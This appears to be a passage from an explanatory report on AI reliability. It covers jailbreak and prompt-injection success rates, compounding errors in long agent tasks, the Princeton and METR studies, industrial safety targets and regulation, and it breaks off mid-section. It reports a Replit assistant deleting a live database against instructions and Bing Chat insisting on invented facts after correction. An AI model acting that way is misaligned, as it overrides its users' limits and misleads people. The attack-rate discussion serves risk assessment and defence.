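
Resistance to attacks during web browsing has improved quickly. In June, 6.5% of attempted attacks on Mythos 5 succeeded with the safeguards then in use, and at least one attack succeeded in 25 of the 129 scenarios. With new safeguards that Anthropic developed afterward, no attack succeeded in any scenario. The Decoder reports the same result for Opus 5. On a later set of 110 scenarios, with Anthropic's strongest protections on, no attack succeeded against Fable 5.1, and one in 1,100 attempts succeeded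 against Fable 5.

Those zeros are encouraging, but the attackers had not had a chance to adapt to the new safeguards. Anthropic built the safeguards in response to the June results, and created the attacks for the later set by testing an older model, Opus 4.7. The results for the original Shade and the stronger version show how much a low rate can rise when the attacker improves. OpenAI has also admitted that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder.

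To estimate its own risk, an organisation also needs to know how often attackers will target it. Suppose a hospital's agent reads 10,000 outside documents a month, and one of them contains an attack with a 0.6% chance of working. The hospital can expect a successful attack about once every 14 years. If somebody targets the hospital with 100 such documents a month, it can expect one about every seven weeks, even though the model is just as robust.

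### Why these measures do not give a failure probability

The hospital's problem applies to jailbreaks too. The number of harmful incidents in a year is

attack attempts × share that succeed × share of successes that cause harm

An attack success rate estimates the chance that an attempt succeeds for one kind of attacker. The expert time and cost an attack requires indicate who could succeed at all, and severity bears on how much harm a success would cause. None of these measures includes the number of attempts, which can differ enormously between systems. A system that resists 99.9% of attacks but faces a million a year will suffer 1,000 successful ones, while one that resists 95% but faces 100 a year will suffer five.

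The factors also affect one another. When a developer strengthens its safeguards, some attackers give up or move to a weaker model, and others work harder. Attackers also have more reason to try to break a more capable model. Hallucination does not involve this kind of response, because a question about a drug dose does not get harder when the model gets better at answering it.

The success rate can also change suddenly. Suppose nobody can jailbreak a system for ten months, then someone publishes a universal jailbreak, and the developer takes three days to block it. The success rate is near zero for most of the year and very high for three days. The yearly average doesn't accurately describe either period, and nobody could have predicted the jailbreak from the first ten months of results.

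Successful attacks tend to hit many systems that share a model at once. If 1,000 clinics use the same model and each has an independent 0.1% chance of a serious failure in a year, about one clinic will fail in a typical year. If the 0.1% is instead the chance that someone finds an attack that works on all of them, the average is still one clinic a year, but no clinic will fail in most years and all 1,000 will fail about once in 1,000 years. An insurer or a health ministry would regard these as very different risks.

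These tests are better at showing that a system is weak than that it is strong. Finding a universal jailbreak for $58 proves that an attacker with the right software can break the system cheaply, however many attackers there are. A failed search shows only that the testers did not find a way in with their methods and budget. A hospital can reasonably use the results to reject a poorly defended model, but it cannot soundly convert 0.41% or $14,200 into the probability that its own system will fail next year.

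## How small error rates add up over long tasks

An agent may take a hundred steps to finish one task, and an error at any step can spoil the result. A model that seems very reliable on single questions can therefore fail most long tasks. Agents do better than multiplying the success rates of each step would suggest, because they correct some of their errors and because errors are concentrated in certain tasks. But they often get different results when they repeat the same task, and they are poor at recognising which of their results are wrong.

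### The arithmetic of many steps

Suppose every step has to succeed, and an error at one step does not affect the chance of an error at another. Then

chance of finishing the task = (success rate per step)^(number of steps)

| Success rate per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

An agent that succeeds at 99% of steps finishes 37% of 100-step tasks. To finish 99% of them, it needs a success rate of 99.99% per step. If a task is ten times longer, the error rate per step must be about ten times lower to keep the same chance of finishing.

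The formula also shows how much shorter tasks have to be when people need high reliability. With a 99% success rate per step, an agent has an even chance of finishing a 69-step task and an 80% chance of finishing a 22-step task, and it can reach a 99% chance only if the task has a single step.

Real agents depart from this model in several ways. They notice and repair some of their errors. For example, if a program does not run, the agent usually gets an error message and can try again. An agent that makes an error in 1% of steps but repairs nine errors in ten has an effective error rate of 0.1%, which raises its chance of finishing a 100-step task from 37% to 90%. (Some systems get a similar benefit by running each step several times and taking a vote.)

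An agent can correct an error only if it notices the error in time. If it misreads a figure in a contract, it may get no sign that anything is wrong. Some errors also cannot be undone. Rabanser and colleagues cite a case in which an AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it.

Errors also cluster on hard tasks. Suppose an agent's success rate per step averages 99%, but is 99.9% in half of its tasks and 98.1% in the other half. If each task takes 100 steps, the agent finishes 90% of the easier tasks and 15% of the harder ones, or about 53% overall. If the rate were 99% in every task, it would finish 37%. Clustering therefore raises the overall success rate and makes failures easier to plan for if people can tell in advance which tasks are hard.

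The model sometimes underestimates how many errors will occur, because one error can lead to others. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat invented facts and kept insisting on them after users corrected it. Its behaviour also became stranger in long conversations, so Microsoft limited their length.

### Running the same task several times

A single run of each task gives an average success rate but can't show whether an agent fails on the same tasks every time. To find out, researchers repeat each task and report pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* runs succeeds, and pass^k, the chance that all *k* succeed.

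If each run has an independent 90% chance of success, at least one of eight runs is almost certain to succeed, but the chance that all eight succeed is 0.9^8, or 43%. The first probability, called pass@8, is useful to a programmer who can test eight attempts and keep one that works. An airline whose agent gets the same refund question from eight passengers should look at the second, pass^8, because it needs all eight answers to be right.

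An agent could also average 90% by always succeeding on nine tasks in ten and always failing on the tenth. Its pass^8, averaged over all the tasks, would then also be 90%. Real agents fall between these extremes. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, reports GPT-5's results on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of these tasks, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

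If GPT-5 had a 50% chance of success on each of the mixed tasks, it would succeed in all eight runs on about 33% of the full set. If it had an independent 50% chance on every run of every task, the figure would be 0.4%. Retrying would help with the mixed third of tasks but not with the third that GPT-5 always fails.

### The Princeton reliability study

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University ran the most detailed study of this kind. They tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026, using two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 questions that can require browsing the web, running code or reading files, and people typically answer more than 90% correctly. In τ-bench, the agent handles requests from simulated airline passengers and succeeds only if the airline's database ends up in the right state. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the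 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser's team used the remaining 26.

Each agent attempted each task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions to include the typos and abbreviations of real users, changed data formats (for example, from "14:00:00" to "2:00 PM"), and made some tools fail. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100. Another language model then checked the record of the agent's actions for rule violations and judged how serious any were.

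The study divides reliability into four dimensions. *Consistency* is how similar the results, steps and costs are when an agent repeats a task. *Robustness* is how much of its normal success rate it keeps when the wording, data formats or tools change. *Predictability* is how well its stated confidence matches its results. *Safety* combines how often the agent breaks rules with how much harm the violations could do. The overall reliability score is an average of the first three. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety separate because an average could hide rare but disastrous failures.

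For consistency of results, each task gets a score of

(2*p* − 1)²

where *p* is the share of runs that succeed. Four successes in five give (1.6 − 1)², or 0.36, and three in five give 0.04. Five successes or five failures give 1. An early preprint used a faulty formula that scored every mixed result as zero. The figures below are from the corrected results in Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*.

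| Measure (1 is best) | Range across 15 agents | Most accurate agent |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.17–0.80 | 0.80 |
| Consistency of results | 0.55–0.87 | 0.85 |
| Robustness to tool failures | 0.81–1.00 | 1.00 |
| Robustness to changed data formats | 0.82–1.00 | 1.00 |
| Robustness to reworded instructions | 0.76–0.96 | 0.90 |
| Calibration | 0.36–0.93 | 0.80 |
| Discrimination (AUROC) | 0.54–0.75 | 0.54 |
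| Share of tasks without a rule violation | 0.67–0.99 | 0.99 |

The most accurate agent's consistency score of 0.85 means it had mixed results on between 16% and 23% of tasks, depending on how many were split four to one and how many three to two. For the least consistent agent, the share was between 47% and 70%. Because the score measures consistency rather than success, the least accurate agent scored 0.80 by failing most tasks every time.

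Some of this variation remained even when the researchers set models to choose the most probable token at every step. They attribute it to causes such as tiny rounding differences and changing server loads. Agents tended to use the same kinds of actions in each run but in a different order, and their costs also varied, especially on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task.

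Rewording the instructions generally did more damage than making tools fail. For the most accurate agent, it removed about a tenth of the successes, while tool failures had almost no effect. This seems backwards, but the tool failures were milder than they first appear. Each call to a tool had a 20% chance of triggering a fault. According to the published procedure, the test software then retried the call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of recovery. The chance that a fault reached the agent was therefore

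0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 2.1%

or about one call in 48. About 90% of these faults were timeouts, refused connections and similar errors that announce themselves. The rest were empty, incomplete or garbled responses. None was a plausible but wrong value, such as another patient's test result, which would be much harder to notice. The high scores show that agents can cope with occasional, obvious faults, but not that they can cope with a long outage or a database that returns wrong information.

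Calibration improved in newer models, especially Anthropic's, but discrimination, the ability of a model's confidence to separate its successes from its failures, did not improve consistently. The most accurate agent had an AUROC of 0.54, barely better than chance. In the airline tasks, most models' confidence was no use for telling which tasks they had got right, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. A company could not safely let most of these agents decide which cases to pass to a person.

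The newest models broke fewer rules, and most violations were of low or moderate severity. The most common was charging or refunding the wrong amount. Even the best agent broke a rule in about 1% of tasks. At that rate, an airline that handled 10,000 requests a day would have violations in about 100 of them.

Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that two tests cover only a small part of what agents do. They ran each test with only one *scaffold*, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its steps, and another might have given different results. The model that checked for rule violations can make mistakes. There were only 26 airline tasks, so each one counts for almost four percentage points of accuracy. The final version of the study fixed a serious problem that sometimes let agents find the answers to GAIA in a file or online.

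### The growing length of tasks

The Princeton study found only small gains in reliability, but METR has found rapid growth in the length of tasks that agents can complete. METR times experts on each task, then runs the agent on it six times. It fits a curve to the results to find the agent's *time horizon*, which is the task length, in human working time, at which the agent's success rate falls to 50% or 80%. A two-hour horizon therefore describes how difficult a task is, not how long the agent works.

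*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reports that in August 2025 METR estimated GPT-5's time horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes for 50% success and 25 minutes for 80%. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that by early March 2026 the 50% estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Its horizon at 80% success was only about an hour.

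If agents made errors at a constant rate, the 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% horizon. For GPT-5 it is less than a fifth, and for Opus 4.6 about a twelfth. Success therefore falls more gradually with task length than it would at a constant error rate, as it would if errors were clustered. But agents also fail some fairly short tasks, so cutting a task's length by two thirds is not enough to raise the success rate from 50% to 80%.

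METR does not publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. It is tempting to extend the existing curve instead. METR's type of curve gives

99% horizon ≈ 50% horizon × (80% horizon ÷ 50% horizon)^3.3

This comes to about 30 seconds for GPT-5 and about 10 seconds for Opus 4.6. The much stronger model is unlikely to have the shorter horizon, so the curve is probably unreliable that far from the data. A 50% or 80% horizon is therefore not a reliable guide to which tasks an agent can complete 99% of the time.

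The growth rate of the 50% horizon is better established than the horizon estimates for individual models. METR (2026) found that the horizon had doubled every 196.5 days over the whole period it studied, and every 130.8 days since 2023. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons themselves too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. METR (2026) also reported that correcting one mistake in its analysis had cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

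Equal proportional increases in the length of tasks AI can complete may not reflect equal gains in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take about two minutes, but that difficulty rises with length beyond 30 minutes. Going from three-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than going from 30-minute tasks to five-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases.

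Since May 2026, METR has warned that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable because it has too few tasks of that length. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added longer and more open-ended tasks. According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that require judgement. For example, models designed AI evaluations, but METR staff considered none of them useful.

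Most of METR's older tasks have clear instructions and an automatic way to check the result. Real work is often messier, and agents seem to do worse at it. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared projections of METR's horizons with data on work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the projected horizons were 33 times as long as the horizon for OpenAI's internal work and 41 times as long as Google's. His figures imply internal horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. Some of the gap may arise because Naam estimated the METR horizons from a general index of test scores, and some because the real work may include tasks that nobody could have completed.

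OpenAI's data also suggests that the kind of task matters a lot. Without help, its agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), which reports on OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving the software that runs trained models. If errors came at a constant rate, an 80% success rate on 12-minute tasks would imply a success rate below 4% on three-hour tasks. The actual 46% is so much higher that length alone cannot explain most of the failures, although researchers may have chosen long tasks they expected the agents to handle.

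### Whether reliability lags behind capability

Rabanser and colleagues found that accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months of models they studied, while overall reliability improved only a little. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. METR's figures can seem to support the same conclusion, because the 50% horizon grew about fivefold in the six months between GPT-5 and Opus 4.6, while the 80% horizon grew less than threefold.

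However, METR finds that the 50% and 80% horizons have followed very similar trends over the long run. With a doubling time of 130.8 days, both should grow about 2.6-fold in six months. The 80% horizon grew by about that much, while the 50% horizon grew faster. But the trend would have put the 50% horizon at about six hours, within the confidence interval for Opus 4.6, so the widening gap could be noise. If so, reliability at any given task improves along with capability, and a later model will complete 80% of the time a task that an agent completes half the time today.

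The Princeton scores are also weaker evidence against this view than the study's conclusion suggests. Across the 15 agents on Princeton's leaderboard, accuracy and overall reliability have a correlation of about 0.92, so more accurate agents are generally more reliable. Part of this correlation comes from the scoring method, because the predictability score penalises confident failures and accurate agents have fewer of them. Reliability rises by only about 0.03 for every ten points of accuracy, but the two scales measure different things, so this does not prove that reliability is improving too slowly.

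Large improvements can also leave the consistency score unchanged. Suppose an agent always succeeds on 80% of tasks and always fails on the other 20%, while its successor always succeeds on 99% and always fails on 1%. Failures have fallen twentyfold, but both agents have a perfect consistency score of 1.

One objection to the study is that a sufficiently capable model would be reliable anyway. Rabanser and colleagues reply that this is true only near perfect accuracy, and that current models are far from it on realistic tasks. They are right that equally accurate agents can differ in reliability. That is a reason to measure reliability separately, but it does not show that reliability is falling behind.

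The evidence for a lag is strongest for discrimination, the ability to tell which results are wrong. Agents have become more accurate without becoming consistently better at this. Whether success rates lag depends on how people use the agents. A hospital that keeps using agents for the same ten-minute task will probably see fewer failures as models improve. If it gives each new model longer tasks instead, its failure rate may not fall.

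## What error rates critical tasks require

Engineers in aviation, nuclear power and the chemical industry limit how often a system may fail according to how much harm a failure would do. The limits range from one failure in ten uses to one in a billion hours. They apply to dangerous failures of a complete system, so they do not directly determine how accurate a language model has to be. When AI would replace people, comparing its errors with theirs is often more useful, but a simple comparison leaves out some of the most serious risks.

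### Safety integrity levels

IEC 61508, a standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), sets requirements for individual *safety functions* in electrical and computer-based safety systems such as emergency shutdown systems and railway signals. In an example from an IEC overview (2022), a valve must open within two seconds when the pressure in a vessel reaches 2.6 bar, to keep the vessel from bursting. Engineers study the possible accidents to decide what the function must do, and use the tolerable risk to decide how reliably it must do it.

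The required reliability falls into one of four safety integrity levels (SILs). *Whitepaper on the topic of how to manage safety instrumented functions (SIFs)* (Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee, 2025) lists their ranges as they appear in IEC 61511, the related standard for the process industries.

| Level | Dangerous failures per demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
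| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

A demand is an event that requires the function to act, such as a rise in pressure. The rate per demand applies to functions needed no more than once a year, and the rate per hour applies to functions that work continuously. Engineers can use either rate for functions in between. A continuous function at SIL 4 may have a dangerous failure at most once in about 11,000 years.

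The target for a particular function comes from a short calculation:

accidents per year = demands per year × chance that the function fails × chance that the other protections fail

Lundteigen and colleagues apply this to a flare system, which burns off unwanted gas. A valve has to open when the gas pressure gets too high, and if it stays shut, a mechanical device should open at a slightly higher pressure. The tolerable accident rate is one in 10,000 years, and their figures imply that the mechanical device fails one time in 100. If the pressure gets too high twice a year, the share of demands on which the valve system may fail is

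0.0001 ÷ (2 × 0.01) = 0.005

or one in 200, which is SIL 2. With 20 demands a year, the limit is one in 2,000, which is SIL 3. An accident would do the same harm in both cases, but the plant relies on the valve ten times as often. An AI agent may make hundreds of decisions a day, so by the same arithmetic it would need a much lower failure rate per decision than a valve that opens twice a year.

### Aviation and nuclear power

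The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) also links the permitted failure rate to the harm. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) gives these limits for the systems of large airliners:

| Type of failure | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, possibly some injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
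| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion |

The FAA's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours applies to each separate failure condition that would be catastrophic, though it is often quoted as if it covered the whole aircraft. If an airliner had 100 such conditions, all exactly at the limit, one of them would occur about every 10 million flight hours. The FAA states that its figures are not goals for the accident rate.

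A manufacturer cannot satisfy the FAA with a calculation alone. With very narrow exceptions, no single failure may cause a catastrophe. If experience suggests that a failure can happen, a calculated probability of one in a billion does not make the design acceptable.

The FAA is also strict about *latent* failures, which nobody detects when they occur. Its rule *System Safety Assessments* (2024), in force since September 2024, limits the risk of a catastrophe caused by two failures when either could stay hidden for more than one flight. The chance that the hidden failure is present must be no more than 1 in 1,000, and the probability of the other failure must be no more than about 1 in 100,000 per flight hour. Hallucinations resemble latent failures because they also occur without any signal that something is wrong.

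In nuclear power, the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) first considers how much radiation a fault could release if nothing stopped it, and how often the fault would occur. According to ONR's *Safety systems* (2024), a plant generally needs no special safety system for a fault that would occur less than once in 10 million years, even if it could expose people outside the site to more than one sievert, a dose that can cause radiation sickness. If a fault this severe occurred once a century, limiting the resulting accident to once in 10 million years would require safety systems that together fail no more than once in every 100,000 times they are needed.

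One computer could not meet that target alone. ONR's *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023) treats one failure in 10,000 demands as the best figure anyone can currently justify for a single computer-based safety system. Inspectors should assume about three failures in ten demands unless there is a strong case for a better figure. If the most important safety functions need several different systems and one of them is computer-based, ONR expects at least one of the others not to be computer-based.

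ONR is this cautious about conventional software, which engineers write line by line and can inspect. A language model's behaviour is much harder to work out from its internal connections, so there seems to be little reason for a regulator to trust the model more.

### From accuracy to dangerous failures

A safety integrity level belongs to a safety function, so a "SIL 3 language model" would make no sense. Accuracy counts every error, including harmless ones and those that somebody catches. A safety target counts only the dangerous failures that get through. To get from one to the other, an engineer needs at least four numbers:

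dangerous failures per hour = uses per hour × error rate × share of errors that are dangerous × share of those that nobody catches

Suppose hospital staff ask a model 20 questions about drugs an hour. It gets 1% wrong, 5% of its errors are dangerous, and pharmacists miss one dangerous error in 100. Then

20 × 0.01 × 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0001

which is one dangerous failure every 10,000 hours, or about every 14 months. This is ten times the highest rate allowed at SIL 1, the least demanding level. The hospital could get down to that rate with a model that is 99.9% accurate, but also by using the same model for only two questions an hour.

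The assumption about pharmacists is generous. The UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) normally assumes that an operator in a well-designed industrial system fails to take the correct action one time in ten, and accepts one in 100 only where the design and training are exceptionally good. If the pharmacists missed one dangerous error in ten, the hospital would have a dangerous failure about every six weeks.

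Even a perfectly accurate model would not make a system safe if its designers had specified the wrong task. For example, a model could calculate every requested dose correctly but miss a patient's allergy because nobody had asked it to check. IEC cites a study of 34 incidents involving industrial control systems, which found that the specification was the primary cause of 44% of them.

### A break-even rule

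When people already do a job, an organisation can compare the cost of their errors with the cost of the AI's. Write h for the human error rate, a for the AI's error rate, L for the average loss from an error and s for the amount the AI saves per case. If the AI handles a case, errors cost an average of a × L. If a person handles it, errors cost h × L, and the organisation also gives up the saving s. The AI is the cheaper choice overall when a × L is less than h × L + s. Dividing by L gives

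a < h + s/L

so the highest acceptable AI error rate is the human rate plus the saving per case divided by the cost of an error. With a human error rate of 1% and a saving of $20 per case, the limits are:

| Cost of an error | Highest acceptable AI error rate |
|---|---|
| $100 | 21% |
| $1,000 | 3% |
| $100,000 | 1.02% |
| $1 million | 1.002% |

An AI that costs less than a person can be worth using even if it makes many more errors, as long as each error costs little. When errors are expensive, the saving hardly matters, and the AI has to be about as accurate as the person it replaces. If the AI costs more than the person, it has to be more accurate. For example, if an AI costs $5 more per case and each error costs $1,000, its error rate must be at least 0.5 percentage points lower than the person's to make up the difference.

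The cost of checking also reduces the saving. If somebody spends $15 worth of time checking each answer, the saving falls from $20 to $5, and the highest acceptable error rate when each error costs $1,000 falls from 3% to 1.5%. That lower limit applies to the errors that remain after checking.

This rule never requires an AI that saves money to be more accurate than a person, which is why its results differ so much from the industrial targets. The FAA bases its limits on how much harm is tolerable, whether or not a person could do better.

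The rule also requires a good estimate of the human error rate, and law and medicine often lack one. Even with accurate figures, the rule leaves out at least three important things.

The break-even rule ignores who bears the harm. Suppose a company handles 1,000 cases with an AI that has an error rate of exactly 3%. It saves $20,000, and the 20 extra errors cost its customers $20,000. Under the rule, this counts as breaking even, although the company has gained at its customers' expense. If the company had to compensate the customers in full, it would have a reason to care about their losses, but few people would accept money as full compensation for a serious injury.

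The rule also doesn't account for whether errors are correlated. The occasional mistakes of 50 clerks in a benefits office will be spread over many kinds of claim. A model with the same average error rate might misapply one rule to everybody with a particular disability, or work well for 11 months and then make thousands of errors after an update. Correlated errors are sometimes easier to correct, because one repair can fix all of them. But they can do a lot of damage before anyone notices, and they may fall entirely on one group of people.

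Catastrophic losses are the most difficult omission to correct. Suppose an error normally costs $1,000, but one AI error in a million costs $10 billion. That possibility adds $10,000 to the average cost of an AI error, for a total of $11,000. If human errors still cost $1,000, the AI's error rate has to be below

(0.01 × $1,000 + $20) ÷ $11,000 = 0.27%

instead of 3%. If one AI error in 100,000 were catastrophic, the limit would be about 0.03%. An organisation might have no way of knowing which of these figures was right, since it could process a million cases without seeing a catastrophe. And if one loss would bankrupt the organisation or kill thousands of people, it is doubtful that an average is the right basis for the decision at all.

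The rule is therefore most useful for frequent, limited and reversible errors, such as mistakes in sorting invoices. It is a poor guide to controlling a power grid. It also assumes that the error rate stays roughly constant, which may not be true if someone is trying to make the AI fail.

### How much better than people AI should be

In *New Paper*, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan ask for 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy when AI works autonomously in high-stakes settings. They chose this range because errors would be rare enough to tolerate even if they were completely unpredictable, so reliability would no longer be an issue. They might still accept a less accurate system if its failures were predictable and limited in severity. They are also more lenient about AI that assists people, since somebody reviews its output.

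They doubt that agents based on language models are on track to reach this range. They expect each tenfold reduction in failures to be about as hard as the one before, so they reject a straight-line projection of their data, which would give perfect reliability in three years. The most accurate agent in their later tests succeeded 80% of the time. Reaching 99.9% on the same tasks would take a 200-fold reduction in failures, and reaching 99.999% a 20,000-fold reduction. Some real tasks, though, are much easier than the ones in those tests.

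The range from 99.9% to 99.999% matches SIL 3 and SIL 4 when failures are counted per demand. However, a SIL 4 function that is called on once a year fails less than once in 10,000 years, while an agent that makes 1,000 decisions a day with 99.999% accuracy makes an error about every 100 days. Accuracy of 99.999% could therefore be far too lenient for an agent that runs a chemical plant, while 99.9% could be needlessly strict for a job in which people make errors 1% of the time and the errors are easy to reverse. Rabanser and colleagues based their range on judgement, not on the consequences of particular errors, so it is best read as a rough guide.

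Others think AI should only have to match people or do slightly better, because waiting for near-perfection also does harm. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the research organisation RAND made this case for self-driving cars in *The Enemy of Good* (2017). They compared allowing the cars on American roads once they were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. In nearly all their scenarios, the earlier introduction saved more lives, in some cases hundreds of thousands over several decades.

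Suppose 40,000 people a year die in crashes, and self-driving cars could take over a quarter of all driving. If the cars were 10% safer, they would prevent about 1,000 deaths a year, so waiting five years for a better car would mean about 5,000 more deaths. The argument for deploying early is stronger if cars improve faster once they are in use, and weaker if an early crash turns the public against them for a decade.

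The same reasoning can apply to medicine. A patient who cannot see a doctor for three months may be better off with an AI that makes more errors than a doctor would, since the alternative is no advice. The reasoning applies much less to court filings, because a lawyer can look up the cases while waiting for a better model.

This argument depends on knowing that the AI is safer. If the cars in the example were 10% more dangerous than human drivers, introducing them early would cause 1,000 extra deaths a year. Errors in the comparison could hide a 10% difference, for example if the cars mostly drive in good weather. It would be reasonable to demand a larger safety margin when the evidence is weak, and to accept a smaller one when the evidence is strong and people can quickly withdraw the system.

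Some people would also rule out certain uses of AI at any measured error rate. The International Committee of the Red Cross has argued since 2021 that governments should ban autonomous weapons that target people, partly because it believes leaving life-and-death decisions to machines is wrong. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. The EU's AI Act bans certain kinds of social scoring, however accurate the scores are.

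Better accuracy does not answer an objection to the use itself, and it can make matters worse, as with a system that tracks a government's critics. The main argument against a complete ban is that it could lead to more deaths if machines eventually made fewer fatal mistakes than people. This argument is serious for weapons that would otherwise have a human operator but much weaker for nuclear weapons, because one mistaken launch could kill millions and no amount of peacetime experience could show that the risk was low enough.

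### The dispute over autonomous weapons

In February 2026, Anthropic and the US Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, disagreed about how the military could use Anthropic's models. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) refused to allow their use for mass domestic surveillance or for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person's involvement.

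Amodei objected to fully autonomous weapons mainly because of their unreliability. He supported partially autonomous weapons like those used in Ukraine, and thought fully autonomous ones might eventually be critical to national defence. But he considered current AI systems "simply not reliable enough" to power them, and thought they would endanger American troops and civilians. He said Anthropic had offered to work with the department to make the systems more reliable, and that the department had not accepted. He also argued that autonomous weapons need proper oversight, which does not yet exist.

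He objected to mass surveillance because he considered it incompatible with democratic values, so greater accuracy would not have changed his mind. Anthropic drew the same distinction in a later statement, saying it excluded the weapons because of unreliability and the surveillance because it violated fundamental rights.

The department wanted permission for "any lawful use". The Deep View's *Anthropic defies Pentagon over AI guardrails* (2026) describes this as a demand that Anthropic roll back its safeguards in both areas. Amodei wrote that the department had threatened to stop using Anthropic's models, label the company a "supply chain risk", and use the Defense Production Act to force it to remove the safeguards. He pointed out that the last two threats contradict each other, since one treats Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other its model as essential.

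The Pentagon presented the dispute differently. Its chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he noted was illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. He said it wanted to use the model for all lawful purposes and would not let a company dictate how it made operational decisions. The day after Amodei's statement, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth said he was directing the department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk.

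Going by these statements, the two sides disagreed more about who should have the power to rule out using current models in fully autonomous weapons than about the use itself. Anthropic wanted a limit in the contract, while the Pentagon wanted to rely on the law and its own policies. One of those policies, Directive 3000.09, requires autonomous weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force and to go through realistic testing. It does not ban fully autonomous weapons or set a maximum error rate.

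Neither side stated an error rate in these exchanges. Amodei did not say how reliable a model would have to be, so there was no agreed test that a better model could pass. The Pentagon has a good argument that an elected government should make military decisions. But a lawful use can still be a bad idea if the equipment is unreliable, and the maker of a model may know more about its failures than the buyer does.

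Autonomous weapons are also a particularly bad fit for the break-even rule. Soldiers misidentify targets too, so a model's error rate could in principle be compared with theirs, but many of the people harmed would be civilians who had no say in the decision. Thousands of drones running the same model could all mistake the same kind of vehicle for a target, and an enemy would have every reason to try to deceive them. A model that matched soldiers' average accuracy in tests could therefore still be much more dangerous in a war. For these reasons, Amodei's position seems right for current models, although it would have been easier to defend if he had stated a standard.

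### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act applies to AI systems the Act classes as high-risk. These include safety components in lifts and other products, many medical devices, and systems used for hiring, credit scoring or managing critical infrastructure. A general-purpose chatbot is not high-risk merely because a doctor or lawyer might use it, and the Act does not cover systems made exclusively for military purposes.

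Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their lives. Providers must state a system's accuracy, and how they measured it, in the instructions for use. The system must also be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, for example through backups, and must resist outsiders who try to change its behaviour by exploiting its weaknesses.

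The AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but does not set a minimum accuracy or a maximum error rate. This is sensible for a law that covers both lifts and hiring software, and aviation law is similar. The American regulation requires catastrophic failures to be "extremely improbable", and the figure of one in a billion comes from FAA guidance that is not legally binding. But aircraft manufacturers have had those figures since the 1970s. Under the AI Act, technical standards and regulators still have to define "appropriate" for each use, and until they do, two providers of similar systems could reasonably choose very different error rates.

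Under the Act's original timetable, Article 15 applies from August 2, 2026 to the listed high-risk uses, such as hiring, and from August 2, 2027 to AI in products with their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, so the original dates may no longer apply.

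## How much testing it takes to show a low error rate

If a hospital needs a model to be wrong less than once in 1,000 answers, 100 correct answers are not enough to show that it meets this target. Halving the target error rate roughly doubles the number of trials needed. A fairly small number of trials can therefore support a modest claim, but testing alone cannot show that a system meets the strictest targets in aviation or nuclear power.

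### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails on a share *p* of trials and each trial is independent. The chance that it gets through *n* trials without failing is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of *p* that would give so clean a run only a 5% chance:

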